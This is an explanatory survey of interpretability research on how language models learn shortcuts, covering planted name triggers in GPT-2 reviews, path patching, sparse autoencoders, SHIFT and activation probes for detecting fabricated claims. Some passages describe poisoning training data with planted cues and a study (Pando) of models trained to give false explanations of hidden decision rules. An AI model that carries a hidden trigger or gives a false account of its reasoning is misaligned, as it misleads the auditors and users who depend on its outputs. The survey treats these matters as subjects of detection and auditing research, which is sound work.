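The model needed very few examples to learn the shortcut. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, it misclassified every review with the opposing actor. A rate of 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, still had a marked effect. At that rate, even a name that matched its usual label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews with the opposing actor.

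To trace the mechanism, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which involves running the model three times:

1. The model reads a positive review that contains the actor tied to criticism, and the researchers record how strongly it favours "A" (negative) over "B" (positive).
2. It reads the same review with a random name in place of the actor's, and they store the activations. The new name has the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart in the first run.
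3. It reads the original review again, but the researchers replace the contribution of one attention head or MLP with the stored one. They also control which later components receive the replacement.

If the preference for "A" drops sharply in the third run, the replaced component was helping to carry the name's influence. Ordinary patching combines a component's direct effect on the answer with its effect through other components. Here the researchers choose which later parts of the model receive the replacement, so they can tell the two effects apart.

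Eshuijs and colleagues averaged the results over 200 reviews. The attention head with the largest effect was 11.2, the third head in the last of GPT-2's twelve layers (numbering starts from zero). Two heads in the layer before, 10.6 and 10.10, had smaller effects. No MLP had a significant direct effect. They call the three heads "label heads".

They then patched again to find which earlier components supplied these heads with information. This time the MLPs mattered, most of all the one in the first layer. Early MLPs probably retrieve information about the actor and write it into the residual stream at the name's position, where the label heads read it and then push the output towards one label at the final token.

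Logit attribution measures that push. A transformer computes each token's logit by multiplying the final activation, number by number, with a fixed list for that token and adding the products. The same calculation works on any single component's contribution z:

LD(z) = z · (u_A − u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the fixed lists for the two labels. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 1). A head that added (3, 1) would have a logit difference of 3 − 1 = 2, a push towards "A". In the trained model, head 11.2 paid more attention to the planted name than to random names, and its logit difference was larger too.

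Eshuijs and colleagues call this decision premature because the push toward a label comes from the name itself, without taking into account what the rest of the review conveys about the film. The decision still happens late in the computation, since the label heads are among the last components to run.

To test whether the proposed circuit explained the full effect, they ran reviews with a random name and patched in only the circuit's signals from the run with the actor tied to criticism. These signals were the first MLP's input to the label heads and those heads' contribution to the output. If the circuit were the whole mechanism, the patch would have changed accuracy as much as the actor's name did. On positive reviews, the name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the patch lowered it by 11.0, which they report as 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6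 points and the patch raised it by 11.4, or 69%. The circuit is therefore part of the mechanism, but a substantial share of the effect travels by other paths.

The researchers turned these findings into a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the intermediate decisions of attention heads back to the input. A head's output is a sum with one term per token, so its contribution towards a label can be divided among the tokens. Suppose a label head contributes 2.0 towards "negative" and 1.8 of this comes from the tokens of one name. Nearly all the head's evidence then comes from a name, which is suspicious in a film review.

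Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and found it particularly effective for detecting shortcuts. The comparison somewhat favours HTA because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 handled this type of cue. HTA may do less well when a shortcut's influence does not pass through a few label heads.

Switching off the heads that HTA identified greatly reduced the influence of the planted names and had little effect on other aspects of the classification. This also supports the causal account, because switching off heads that merely reacted to the names would not have reduced the names' influence. But the classification task had only two possible answers, so the result is weak evidence that switching off heads would do little damage in a chatbot, where each head may serve many purposes.

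### From a planted cue to natural ones

Unlike ordinary use, ActorCorr involved a narrow task and GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers also had to know the cue to build the pairs of inputs that path patching requires.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted more complicated rules in a larger model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An investigator, itself a language model, saw ten decisions and had to work out the rule without being told it. A second language model then applied the rule it proposed to 90 new cases.

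Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, others had learned to give a false explanation, and others had no training in explanation. The investigator saw either the ten decisions alone or the ten decisions and one other source of information. The table shows how many of the new decisions the investigator predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
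|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, gradient-based scores for the ten facts added about three to five points. The logit lens, which applies the same calculation as logit attribution to the whole residual stream after each layer, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did circuit tracing or sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features.

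Gradient scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, while logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it.

Even the gradient scores gave limited help. When the rules were based on four facts, the investigator was 60.8% accurate with the scores and 57.2% accurate without any tool, although the scores made it much better at naming the relevant facts. Zhong and colleagues regard their set-up as easier than a real audit because it lists every possible cue by name. However, unlike a real auditor, the investigator could not choose which cases to look at.

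Natural shortcuts in larger models provide a more direct test. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, sentences to complete. A typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Given two candidate answers, the models preferred the correct one on at least 91.8% of sentences without a negation but on only 45.2% to 57.6% of those with one. Adding the negation almost always shifted their preferences in the right direction, but often not far enough, because another part of each model outweighed the part that processed the negation.

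To find the second part, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the final token could attend only to itself and the meaningless first token. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64.2% and 68.7%. Attention in the middle and later layers had been promoting words that go with the concept, such as "bird" with "fly", regardless of the negation. This resembles the label heads in GPT-2, although nobody had planted this shortcut. Training checkpoints from one model, OLMo 2, suggest that the shortcut formed early in pre-training.

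The resemblance is limited because Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention in a range of layers, not three heads, and the models still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong. They also chose the best of all possible starting layers using the same sentences they used for scoring, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller.

Other natural shortcuts depend on different parts of a model. Qwen 2.5 improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised answers and locates the trigger for retrieving them in layers 18 to 20. The researchers could strengthen or suppress the shortcut by scaling the input to particular MLP neurons in those layers. A search confined to late attention heads, where path patching showed the strongest direct effects in GPT-2, could have missed these neurons.

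The location can also vary between models given the same task. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems containing one detail that is provably irrelevant by algebra. In one, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a stated floor area, and the model must find the object's kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions, but the probability it gave this answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. The researchers counted a model as affected if the probability fell by a factor of at least about 1.65. By this measure, irrelevant details affected Qwen on 50.0% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B on 22.9%.

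In Qwen, switching off four attention heads in layer 16 removed the effect on 20 strongly affected problems, and one of the four accounted for almost all of the change. Accuracy on 40 other problems barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%. However, the intervention overcorrected on average, leaving the model more confident with the distracting detail than with the original one. It also had little effect on most problems where the varying detail was the unit of measurement, such as 200 W or 0.2 kW. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model at the places Mishra and colleagues tested.

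They also trained a probe on Qwen's activations to predict, before the model answered a problem, whether irrelevant details would affect its answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. With 135 problems, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

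## Sparse features: finding a shortcut that was not named in advance

Path patching and probes require researchers to name what they are looking for in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network that learns from ordinary text to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features. Researchers can then read through the features that affect a classifier's output and may find one they did not expect.

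### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and gives every feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction v by its strength f and adds up the results, together with a constant b, to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, give the standard loss that training tries to make as small as possible:

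L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalises the strengths, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. Strengths of 3 and 4 on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 0.7. A strength of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 0.5. Training therefore tends to assign a direction to any pattern that occurs often, such as one that appears whenever a text mentions nursing. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.

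Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so the features start without labels. To label one, people or a language model read the texts on which it activates most strongly and look for what they share. The direction for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 is one such feature.

Features are easier to interpret than neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable both were on a scale from 0 to 100, and random features averaged 52.8 while random neurons averaged 32.6. But an activation rebuilt from features never exactly matches the original. In the small model studied in that paper, the missing part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. A shortcut carried by that part would not show up as a feature.

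### Estimating which features matter

That model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. Removing every feature in turn and rerunning the model would have taken far too long. The gradient gives a quick estimate for all of them together:

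effect of removing a feature ≈ −f × g

Here f is the feature's strength, and the gradient g is how much some measure of the output rises per unit of strength. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the label's log-probability, removing the feature should lower that log-probability by about 0.6.

The simple estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's strength. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, with ten points between zero and full strength. Compared with the exact effects, the simple estimates were mostly accurate but too low in the earliest layers, where the ten-point estimates were considerably better.

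### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these rankings in SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for removing a classifier's shortcuts. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training example right by recognising gender alone. A separate balanced set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

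A simple linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over each biography, identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time on the balanced set. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female.

SHIFT first ranks features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy, using only the biased training set. Here, 67 features passed the threshold. The researchers inspected each one, looking at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant to the task. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They marked 55 features as irrelevant in total and set them to zero.

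Removing features can also damage the classifier's ability to do its real task, so SHIFT can optionally finish by retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off. This can help because most of the information about gender is gone, leaving the classifier to rely on information about profession.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The last column is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

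| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
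| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography that separated gender from profession. The concept bottleneck, which restricts the classifier to measuring how closely a text resembles 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", did worse. Two other methods had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to choose what to remove. Removing neurons this way still did much worse than SHIFT. Removing features this way matched SHIFT's overall accuracy but did worse in the worst group, so the human judgements about which features to remove were good.

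### Would deleting "she" do as well?

Anyone who suspects that gender is the problem can delete the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a classifier on the remaining text. This works about as well as SHIFT with retraining, overall and in the worst group, if the classifier uses an early layer of Pythia-70M. It works less well on the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

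Much of SHIFT's own gain also comes from a few features in the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each word. SHIFT may therefore have worked here because it effectively deleted gendered words. If so, it would probably fail on shortcuts that deleting words can't remove.

SHIFT's main advantage over deleting words is that it doesn't require knowing which words matter. It starts from whatever affects the classifier, so in principle it can expose a correlation nobody had noticed. The biographies are weak evidence for this advantage, because Marks and colleagues had arranged the correlation themselves and knew what to look for when they judged the features. Someone unaware of the correlation would probably have noticed it too, since many of the features simply responded to gendered names and pronouns. But counting words would also have revealed it, since "she" must be far more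 common in the nurses' biographies than in the professors'.

A fairer experiment would use a shortcut that no list of words captures, such as whether a reviewer seems to have actually used the product. One team would plant it in some classifiers and leave others clean. A second team, not told the cue, would search for it with SHIFT. Other teams would get the same data and time to try word-importance scores followed by deletion, a plain probe, or the automatic search by Ravuru and Srivastava.

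The organisers would record whether each team named the cue, how often it reported a shortcut in a clean classifier, and how accurate its repaired classifier was on balanced data. The reply would be right if SHIFT found and removed cues that the simpler methods missed. If SHIFT failed on the same cues as word deletion, it would take more work for no better result.

### From human judgement to a benchmark

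*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) made SHIFT easier to repeat by replacing the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude was given the five texts that activated the feature most and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. It then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession. Because these concepts were named in advance, this version omits the most important step for discovery, identifying a shortcut that nobody has named.

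The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where the model's ratings differed from theirs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Even after the adjustments, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the model tended to rate related features as unrelated. This is a serious weakness in an automatic version of SHIFT, because much of the method's value depends on these judgements.

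They also tried a method that needs no judge, in which they trained a probe on the gender labels and removed the features that contributed most to it. SAEBench uses this method in its spurious-correlation task. The task therefore tests whether an autoencoder separates a known cue from other information, not whether anyone could discover the cue.

The benchmark's task covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious cue, and four pairs of product categories, with the sentiment of the review as the cue. Its score is

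S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. The original experiment on biographies would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, without retraining. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still uses the task, explains, the benchmark does not retrain the classifier either.

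Scores on the benchmark are much lower. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and got an average score of 0.17 after removing ten features and 0.35 after removing 500. These scores are not directly comparable with 0.86, because the model and most of the tasks differ, and because Marks and colleagues removed features from many places in the model. Still, a single autoencoder recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, even when the method was given the cue and could remove 500 features.

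Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that most designs scored worse as the number of features grew. They suspect that larger autoencoders split one concept into many narrow features, so removing a few of them leaves much of the cue behind. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, mostly improved with size and scored best on Gemma 2 2B. It had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

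Chanin, who was also an author of SAEBench, now advises against using the spurious-correlation score to compare autoencoders. With 500 features removed, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that untrained ones were better. With ten removed, it still fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial activations whose true features were known, autoencoders that recovered those features better tended to score worse when many features were removed. These results cast doubt on the benchmark's rankings, including the apparent superiority of some designs, but they do not rule out removing a shortcut by removing features.

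### Sparse features against simple probes

If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, classifiers built on them should need less data and be less affected by noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers imagined a developer who trains five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations and keeps whichever does best on held-out data. They added probes built on sparse features to the developer's options. With plenty of data, the developer switched to a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new test examples fell slightly. Adding sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When the researchers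 corrupted some training labels, a sparse probe did no better than logistic regression, which weights and adds up the numbers in an activation. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, logistic regression generally did better than the sparse probe.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise a second study, by Wu and colleagues, in which four methods detected concepts better than sparse features did across a set of 500. The four included logistic regression and asking a language model directly. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

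Peng and colleagues argue that both studies tested the wrong use of sparse autoencoders, because the researchers had specified every concept in advance. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so there is little reason to expect it to beat a probe that has labels for the concept. Autoencoders would be more useful for listing candidate concepts when nobody knows what to label. In one example they cite, researchers used sparse features to find what predicted people's choices between chatbot answers. People often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. A model trained on such choices could learn either pattern as a shortcut, but the researchers analysed only the data and did not check whether a trained model had done so.

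Kantamneni and colleagues found an unexpected shortcut in one of their tasks, which was to tell human text from ChatGPT text. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, and it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. When the researchers checked the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this task without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

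The researchers could have made the same discovery with a simple probe. When they ran their logistic-regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. So the need to find unknown concepts, rather than detect known ones, is not by itself a reason to prefer sparse features to probes. But the researchers ran this check after a sparse feature had already led them to punctuation, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed the pattern with the probe alone. A probe also combines everything that predicts the label into one direction. If a classifier used punctuation, text length and a particular word, the strongest of these could hide the others, whereas an autoencoder might give each its own feature.

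Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a method similar to SHIFT on three of the tasks with shifted test data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight features that differed most between the two classes, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so spurious features were not the main reason the probes failed.

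### When the wording changes

SHIFT also depends on a feature's label staying accurate in new contexts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the 20 most active features stayed the same when a sentence was reworded. They used five small open models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. But researchers have applied closely related features to much larger models in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one particular output.

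Overlap here is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 11 features have an overlap of 11/29, or 0.38. Replacing one word with a synonym gave average overlaps across layers ranging from 0.37 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders to 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 0.13 to 0.54.

Some of this change may be correct, because the rewording sometimes changed GPT-2's computation too. The model predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word replacements. The researchers also searched for rewordings that disturbed the features, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

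The instability matters most when someone reads the features for a single input, for example to decide whether a request is dangerous. It affects SHIFT less because SHIFT ranks features over a whole training set, but SHIFT can still miss a cue that different features represent in different wordings. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. Similarly, switching off a feature for English pronouns might leave a gender shortcut intact in French biographies.

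## Classifiers trained on activations to flag fabrications

Kantamneni and colleagues found that when researchers have labels for what they want to detect, a plain probe usually does at least as well as sparse features. Researchers can label fabrications by looking claims up. The main attraction of a probe is that it takes little compute to run, because it uses activations the model has already computed and needs no extra answers or web searches. It might also catch an error that the model repeats every time, which consistency checks cannot do.

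### Training a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 that the text is fabricated.

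Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty of −log p for each fabricated example and −log(1 − p) for each sound one. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the text is fabricated and 1.70 if it is sound.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that scoring an answer takes less than half a millisecond once the activations have been computed. It also gives a reason to prefer a linear probe to a multilayer one, which is that a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, so its success reveals less about what the activations already contained.

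### True and false sentences

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early detector of this kind, called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Despite the title, the sentences were labeled only as true or false. The dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and most were made from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true sentence that hydrogen has atomic number 1, and replacing the 1 with a value from another row gave the false sentence that hydrogen has atomic number 34.

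Azaria and Mitchell ran each sentence through two open models with about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and OPT, and recorded activations from five layers. The classifier in their method, SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They always tested it on a topic missing from its training data, so memorising which cities are in which countries would not have helped it classify sentences about animals.

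Using the best layer of each model, the classifier labelled 83% of sentences correctly for Llama 2 and 71% for OPT, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's activations was right only 54% of the time, which suggests that the wording of the sentences did not reveal the correct labels. OPT was also right about 54% of the time when shown a few labelled examples and asked to judge the next sentence.

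SAPLMA did less well on sentences written by a model. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the study and compared the results with the original ones. On 245 sentences by OPT, the original classifier had an AUROC of about 0.76 using one of the later layers. But its accuracy was only 62% to 64% at the usual threshold of 0.5, because it gave most sentences a high probability of being true. The best threshold was nearly 0.9, which a developer could find only by labelling some of the new sentences.

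Many of the original false sentences were also absurd, such as one about zebras flying. Servedio and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the models' own answers to trivia questions, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. Average accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%. The test is demanding because each question appears with both right and wrong answers, so a classifier has to tell the answers apart and cannot do well by recognising hard questions.

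### Labels without an answer key

A probe can also learn to predict the model's uncertainty, without needing reference answers for training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer each training question once and stored an activation from that answer. The researchers then sampled ten more answers, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled the question as high or low entropy. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the stored activation, so the trained probe needs only one answer to each new question.

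The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They worked almost as well when applied to activations at the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question before generating an answer.

Kossen and colleagues also trained ordinary probes to predict whether answers were correct. These detected wrong answers about as well as the semantic entropy probes on familiar kinds of question, but did worse on kinds missing from the training data, by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points depending on the model. This may be because a probe trained on correctness learns which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset, which may not hold in another. Sampling ten answers and calculating their semantic entropy directly still worked better than either probe.

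These probes can also learn shortcuts. On a set of biomedical questions, the probe's AUROC was very high even in the early layers of Llama 2 7B. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was recognising yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

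A semantic entropy probe probably misses the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, because these errors would be labeled "low" entropy in training and the probe would learn to treat them as safe. Catching these errors requires labels from outside the model.

### Choosing a layer and a token

A model with 32 layers that writes a 100-token answer produces 3,200 activations, and a simple probe uses one of them. The last layer is seldom the best choice, perhaps because it mostly serves to predict the next token. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a small classifier on each layer of several models. The best layer was always in the middle, but its position varied with the model and the dataset.

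Training a classifier on every layer is slow, so one method chooses a layer without using labels. It estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe how the activations vary. This typically peaks in the middle layers and again near the end. The method chooses the first clear peak, on the hypothesis that it reflects meaning while the later one reflects wording. The chosen peak was usually at or near the best layer.

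The choice of token also matters. The activations at the last token of an answer can contain information from everything before it, but by then the model may have started repeating itself or drifted off topic. Wang and colleagues got better results from the last token of the first sentence. Earlier work found that the token stating the answer worked better than the last one, but identifying that token may require the correct answer or a second model.

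The layer and token where a probe works best in one model may be a poor choice in another. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on every layer for the first three and last three tokens of answers to questions about films. For Mistral 7B, the best position was layer 14 at the first token. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a probe at that position had an AUROC about 7 points below the best one. They therefore built a detector that takes the activations from all the layers and tokens together as input, as an image classifier does with a grid of pixels. It consistently outperformed ordinary probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset.

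### Finding invented names in long answers

Most of these studies gave each short answer a single label. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, only some of them invented, so a reader needs to know which ones to doubt. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. They looked for fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end.

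LongFact++ is based on LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and is ten times larger. Most of the new prompts are about narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others ask about notable people and landmark court cases, or ask for references. All the prompts request as many specific details as possible, which encourages fabrication.

Claude Sonnet 4 then read each answer, picked out the entities, searched the web for them and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as fabricated, so a true but obscure detail could count as a fabrication if the search failed to confirm it.

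To check the labels, one person independently looked up 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second check, the researchers had a language model reword 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every inserted error that it selected for checking, and missed the rest because it did not select them. Real fabrications are probably harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts.

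These labels are used for both training and testing, so a probe's score measures its agreement with Claude's searches, which can differ from the truth. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the AUROC rose by only about 0.01. This suggests the scores do not depend much on which model did the labelling, although two Claude models may well make similar mistakes.

#### Scoring a span by its worst token

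A label covers a whole span of text, but the error may lie in a single token. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the right year is 2001, only the last digits are wrong. Training every token in the span to score high would teach the probe that "born" and "in" are suspicious. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss applies cross-entropy to every token, with ten times the weight for tokens inside a labelled entity. The span loss applies cross-entropy only to the highest-scoring token in each span. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe moves from learning from all the tokens to concentrating on the most informative one in each span.

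Suppose a fabricated span has four tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average token loss is 1.58, even though the probe has found the error. The span loss uses only the highest score, 0.9, and is 0.11. If the same span were correct, the span loss would be 2.30, so a low loss on a correct span requires a low score for every token.

Some of the probes also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of trainable weights to the model's layers while the original weights stay fixed. Training these weights makes the model's activations easier for the probe to classify. This improves detection, but the score then depends partly on the added weights and not only on what the original model's activations contained.

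LoRA can also damage the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, training LoRA without a safeguard cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities brought accuracy back to 71.2% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.854.

#### Results

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first three columns of figures show AUROC, and the last shows the share of fabrications or wrong answers that the LoRA probe catches at a 10% false positive rate.

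| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | LoRA probe's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' training data included no medical questions from HealthBench and no mathematics from MATH. The result on mathematics is surprising because the probes were trained only on entities. It suggests they detect something broader than invented names, perhaps a general sign that the model is unsure or mistaken.

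Asking the model directly worked much less well on long answers than on short ones. When Obeso and colleagues pointed to a sentence in a model's long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

The comparison with semantic entropy on long answers probably overstates the probes' advantage. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. But a sentence that begins "She was born in" can correctly continue with a year or a town, so variation doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by writing specific questions about each claim.

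The trivia result is also less impressive than it looks, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. A probe could do well on these by detecting which questions are too hard for the model, without using information about the answer. This may partly explain why their probe scored 0.98 while SAPLMA scored close to chance on the trivia answers that Servedio and colleagues chose, although the models and probes also differed.

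On long answers, a probe might use a similar shortcut and flag whole categories of detail, such as page numbers in references. Obeso and colleagues found evidence against this when they measured the AUROC separately within categories such as dates, people and organisations, and got broadly similar results. A probe that only told risky categories from safe ones would have scored about 0.5 within each.

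Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but they are a poor substitute in training. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that linear probes on activations from four layers scored individual tokens poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, against 0.77 to 0.83 for a method that used no activations. On Llama 2 7B, the probes still did worse than the other method after a search of all 32 layers. One likely reason Obeso and colleagues got better results is that they score an entity by its highest-scoring token, so a probe can succeed without identifying exactly which tokens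 are wrong.

### False alarms and lost answers

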